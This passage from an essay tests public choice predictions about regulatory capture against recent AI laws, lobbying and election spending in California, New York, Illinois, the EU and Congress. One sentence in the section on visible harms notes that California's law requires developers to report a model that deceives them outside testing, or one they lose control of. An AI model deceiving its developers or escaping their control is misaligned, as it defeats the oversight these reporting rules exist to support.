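In *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), a reply posted on LessWrong later that month, Kuperman asks how such a law would ever pass. Kuperman argues that Congress often ignores what voters want unless its members might lose their seats over it. Most Americans have supported legal marijuana since 2013, yet it remains illegal under federal law. More Americans have favoured than opposed ending the embargo on Cuba since 1999, but the embargo continues. Kuperman also rejects the hope that politicians will act to save their own lives, because even leading researchers disagree about the danger and AI companies are lobbying hard against regulation.

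Public choice economists would recognise this as an argument from incentives, used here as a reason to get into politics. If members of Congress mostly want to be re-elected, people who want an AI law have to make members lose votes for opposing it. The examples of marijuana and Cuba show how hard this is. Both issues are much easier to understand than AI, yet decades of favourable polls weren't enough, since few people choose a candidate for either reason.

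Commenters wondered who Kuperman was arguing with, since several AI safety groups were already lobbying and LessWrong had published appeals for particular candidates. Kuperman wanted Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who funds much of the field's work, to run for president. One commenter would rather have a 10% chance of persuading an ordinary president to sign a treaty than a 1% chance of electing a president who already wanted one. Kuperman answered that campaigners could do both, and that politicians wouldn't listen until they saw that voters cared.

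Others draw the same conclusion from evidence that is usually used against regulation. *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?* cites the American response to COVID-19 as a reason to doubt that the government could handle superintelligence even if its leaders agreed on what to do, then calls for a mass movement. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that in 2023 the industry had seven times as many meetings about AI with the European Commission as civil society groups did. Stigler would have taken that as a sign that the industry would end up writing the rules, but the post uses it to argue that campaigners should ask for more meetings.

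## What recent AI laws and lobbying show about the predictions

Between September 2025 and July 2026, the governors of California, New York and Illinois signed laws on catastrophic risks from the most powerful AI models. Over the same period, the European Union postponed part of its AI Act and AI investors and executives spent heavily on American elections. These events allow a rough check of three predictions from public choice: that established companies will shape the rules to burden smaller rivals, that organised interests will beat the scattered public, and that officials will overreact to harms voters can see while neglecting unfamiliar risks.

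### Who the rules burden

All three state laws cover "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and put their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. California's law, SB 53, counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. New York's RAISE Act uses California's thresholds, as the law firm Davis Polk notes, and Illinois's SB 315 largely follows both laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The main differences appear in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026):

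| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue that brings the main duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Independent audits | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | None | Yes, broader than California's |

Stigler's theory predicts rules that keep newcomers out, but these laws require little of newcomers. In California, a developer above the computing threshold but below the revenue threshold mainly has to report serious incidents and publish a short notice for each new model, with facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses. The law's stated aims, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), include not "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

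Lobbying made the exemption bigger. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists changes made "to address opposition concerns", including an increase in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. New York originally defined large developers by how much computing they used, but a 2026 amendment replaced this with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A new laboratory that raises billions from investors but sells little therefore escapes the main duties in both states, although it may be the sort of rival that established companies fear.

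California's Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, did ask the state to cover small developers. They wrote that SB 53 should focus on a model's risk and not its developer's size, and pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small firm with a powerful model. This is the closest example in the record of established companies seeking rules against their rivals. But in Illinois, the trade group NetChoice (2026) argued almost the opposite. It told legislators that startups would suffer most from SB 315 because large companies can absorb the costs more easily, and asked them at least to remove the audits, which only companies with more than $500 million in revenue have to pay for. The trade groups in both states seem to have wanted weaker laws and to have used whichever argument about small companies was available.

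A weaker version of the prediction may still hold among the companies the laws cover. A hypothetical $2 million audit would cost 0.4% of revenue at a company with $500 million in revenue, but only 0.004% at one with $50 billion.

Anthropic supported SB 53. It wrote to legislators that the bill would formalise what it and many other leading developers already did, and would create "a level playing field". It argued that without such a law, competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety work. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, also described it as turning voluntary commitments into law. A company with high safety costs gains when its competitors have to pay them too, so Anthropic could be both Yandle's Baptist and his bootlegger. But the competitors here are other giant companies, and Anthropic praised the bill's exemption for small ones in its letter.

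The history of the technology industry also counts against the prediction. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, concedes that in recent decades technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to shut out competitors. It predicts more trouble from the many other interest groups that could pressure such a regulator.

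### What organised opponents won

Opponents of regulation had their clearest victory in September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and stricter bill. Both houses of the California legislature had passed it over the objections of Google, Meta and OpenAI. Newsom said he vetoed it because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. But a year later he signed SB 53, which also concentrates on the largest developers. His stated objection therefore can't fully explain the veto, which makes the influence of lobbying more plausible. However, SB 53 was a much lighter law, based on disclosure, and it followed a report by experts he had appointed. Newsom could learn little about public opinion from the polls in 2024, because those done for the bill's supporters and opponents described it differently and got opposite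 results.

By September 2025 more than 50 organisations had registered support for SB 53, while nine opposed it or demanded changes. The supporters included trade unions, parents' groups and much of the AI safety movement. The nine were mostly business associations, and they won large concessions. Legislators dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed protection for contractors who report dangers, and added confidentiality for companies' risk assessments of models they use internally. A state emergency office receives summaries of these assessments, but journalists and outside scientists can't see them. As with the electricity commissions that Leaver studied, the companies may be the only ones in a position to complain about what the office does.

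Dropping the audits comes close to meeting the standard of proof for capture that Carpenter and Moss proposed. Newsom's expert group had emphasised independent evaluation, which gives a defensible account of the public interest. The bill moved away from that advice, and according to the official analysis, it was narrowed because of opponents' concerns. That change helped the largest companies. However, legislators also raised the threshold for developer size, which helped smaller companies, even though the same experts had warned against thresholds based on size. Even if this was capture, it was the weak kind, because companies must still disclose more under the remaining rules than they had to before.

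New York also made concessions on its AI law. An amendment cut the penalties by 90%, leaving a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *Show Your Work*, a report from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the state "quietly stripped" an audit requirement during months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence.

Illinois kept its audits despite opposition from NetChoice and the two technology associations that had objected in California. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. At a committee hearing, Senator John Curran, a Republican, complained that nothing in it would stop his next-door neighbour from serving as an auditor. According to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, legislators then clarified who could conduct the audits and moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028. They took suggestions from Anthropic,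 a safety group called Secure AI, the state's emergency agency and Senate Republicans. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, as LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records, and Curran became a co-sponsor.

Olson's theory is consistent with this if the safety groups count as a small, committed lobby. But then it predicts a contest between organised groups, but not which one will win. The support of two leading AI companies may have mattered more than the safety groups' efforts, or it may have given politicians an excuse to do what they already wanted.

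### Europe and Congress

Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to take effect in August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026). *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, cites reports that the European Commission uncritically adopted the industry's call to "simplify" the Act before it had fully taken effect. Job applicants wrongly rejected by software are scattered and often never find out, so Olson would have expected them to lose to the industry.

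The Commission said the delay was needed because the technical standards companies needed to comply with weren't ready. That is a good reason for delay, but it doesn't rule out lobbying. One policy expert suggested in early 2024 that some companies might be deliberately slowing the bodies that write AI standards. If so, industry created the problem that the postponement was meant to solve. But this was one person's suspicion, and writing technical standards is slow even when everyone cooperates.

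In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI safety bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. Safety advocates objected that it was weaker than the main bill already in Congress, according to The Next Web's "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash" (October 2026). Model evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only if it convinced a court that catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

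Anthropic had told California legislators in 2025 that it preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, so overriding state laws was not a sudden reversal for the company. The episode also shows that access to Congress has limits. Critics could read the draft only because someone leaked it, but once they had read it, they forced a promise of changes.

### Money in the 2026 elections

AI money also went into super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress. The larger network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's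 president, Greg Brockman, is another major donor. Anthropic backs its rival, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards.

More than a quarter of the money went into one primary election in New York City. Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was running for Congress, and the two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Stan puts spending for Bores at about $15 million and spending against him at more than $8.1 million. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety, so the side that wanted less regulation defeated him without getting an opponent of regulation in his place.

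Leading the Future did no better in November. Its affiliates spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, and she lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

Lobbies can influence policy without winning elections, so these defeats are weaker evidence against the theory than they seem. Sledge found that just 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, and Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats. A donation to someone who is almost certain to win can't change the result, but it may buy the winner's attention afterwards. Votes on AI bills in the new Congress will test the theory better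 than the election results.

The data centre votes also fit Olson's reasoning better than they first seem to. A data centre's neighbours live with the noise and may pay more for electricity, while its benefits spread across the country. These harms are concentrated enough for people to organise against it, and a ballot measure lets them decide without going through a legislator.

### Visible harms and unfamiliar risks

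Politicians have acted quickly and firmly against sexual images made with AI, a harm that is easy to picture. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which requires online platforms to remove intimate images, whether real or AI-generated, within 48 hours if the person shown did not consent to their publication. The House approved it by 409 votes to 2. In Europe, the amendment that postponed the high-risk duties, which deal with less visible harms, also banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. That ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's "AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying" (December 2026).

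Chatbot regulation shows a similar pattern. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025, after several families said that chatbots had contributed to their teenagers' suicides. The law requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and it lets people harmed by a violation sue. Illinois's law on catastrophic risk, by contrast, gives private citizens no right to sue.

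But none of this proves that officials overreacted. A fake nude picture seriously harms an identifiable person, and banning the software deprives the public of almost nothing. Politicians also had little to fear from organised opponents, since no respectable lobby defends such apps. On the day Newsom signed the chatbot law, he vetoed a stricter bill because he thought it might stop minors from using these chatbots altogether. If he had feared only being blamed for visible harm, he would have signed both.

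Officials haven't simply neglected unfamiliar risks either. Three states passed laws about AI catastrophes that have never happened, often with almost no votes against. Blame asymmetry better explains what the laws contain. Amendments to SB 53 narrowed some kinds of reportable incident. If thieves copy a frontier model, or its developer loses control of it, the developer has to report this as a critical incident only if it results in death or injury. Developers do have to report a model that deceives them outside a test in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk, even if no one is hurt. But the state would never learn of many of the other near misses that Hanson's liability proposal relies on.

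The theory's best-known prediction about regulators, that they block too much, has so far failed in AI. None of the three states requires official approval before a company releases a model. A drug company has to prove to the FDA that its product is safe and effective, whereas Anthropic's draft would have required the government to prove that a model was dangerous. Officials can't be blamed for approving a harmful model because legislators haven't given them the job of approving models.

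Opinion polls don't explain why the laws on catastrophic risk are milder. Birhane and colleagues cite a British survey in which 72% of respondents said stronger regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, and an American one in which 60% would be uncomfortable with its use in their health care. A third survey, of about 2,000 people, found that 68% were concerned about privacy and civil rights. These figures suggest broad support for regulation, but they mostly concern familiar harms and don't show how many people would change their vote over AI, which Kuperman thought mattered more to Congress.

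### What researchers have found about capture

The first detailed study of capture in American AI policy, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, found little sign that companies wanted to shut out competitors. It drew on 17 interview sessions in January and February 2024 with policy experts, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted it was happening. One said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model can cost a billion dollars, because the cost already keeps most people out.

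The concessions in California and New York fit those fears well. What happened with SB 53 is close to another expert's suggestion that large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law, so that they avoided new costs while competitors had to catch up.

Most of the experts didn't think companies had already captured American policy. They worried more about companies deciding what officials discuss, which came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, than about donations, which four considered important before the super PACs. They also named 14 goals for AI regulation, from preventing harm to encouraging innovation. People who disagree about those goals will also disagree about which policies count as capture.

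Industry can also capture an agency by overwhelming it with technical information. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for this in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract each comment's sources and compared them by type of commenter. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than others. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture agencies through information.

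Their method would miss some kinds of influence. They removed reports attached to comments, so a company that attached its own research would seem to have supplied less evidence than it did. Citations also don't show whom officials listened to. Tran and colleagues mention a study of 854 federal rules, which found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. A company that can meet officials privately also has less need to submit public comments.

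Birhane and colleagues reached a much gloomier conclusion in 2026, after listing 27 ways companies can capture AI regulation and finding 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common justification in the articles was that regulation stifles innovation. But the list includes breaking or aggressively interpreting copyright or labour law, which a company can do without any influence over a regulator. They also state that they didn't try to measure how much capture occurs, so their count shows that journalists often describe such behaviour but doesn't show that it usually works.

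### Three laws that copied one another

The theory explains the dropped audits, the smaller penalties and Europe's delay better than it explains the exemption for small companies or Illinois's nearly unanimous vote for audits. Peltzman's version, in which politicians give something to each side, fits all of these results, but it would also have fitted if California had kept its audits and Illinois had dropped them.

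The three state laws also provide less evidence than three independent laws would. Suppose a law has a 20% chance of exempting small developers if large companies have captured the process, and an 80% chance if they haven't. One exemption then multiplies the odds against capture by four, and three independent exemptions would multiply them by 4³, or 64. But New York changed its law to match California's, and Illinois largely followed both. If the later states simply copied the threshold, the three exemptions together multiply the odds by only about four.

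Industry is also hard to treat as a single interest. OpenAI endorsed Illinois's law while its president was financing a campaign for national rules that would override state ones. Wei and colleagues also noted that many companies supported regulation in public but much less so in private. A public endorsement may therefore be a poor guide to what a company's lobbyists asked for.

Most of Stigler's predictions concern what happens after a law takes effect, when public attention fades and the companies keep talking to the officials. California's law has been in force only since January 2026, and those of New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. The companies that Illinois regulates will choose and pay their own auditors, under rules on competence and conflicts of interest. From 2028, the audit reports will show whether auditors are willing to criticise a client. Starting in 2027,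 California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the thresholds. If established companies then lobby to extend the law to smaller rivals while seeking exemptions for themselves, Stigler's prediction will look much more plausible than it does now.
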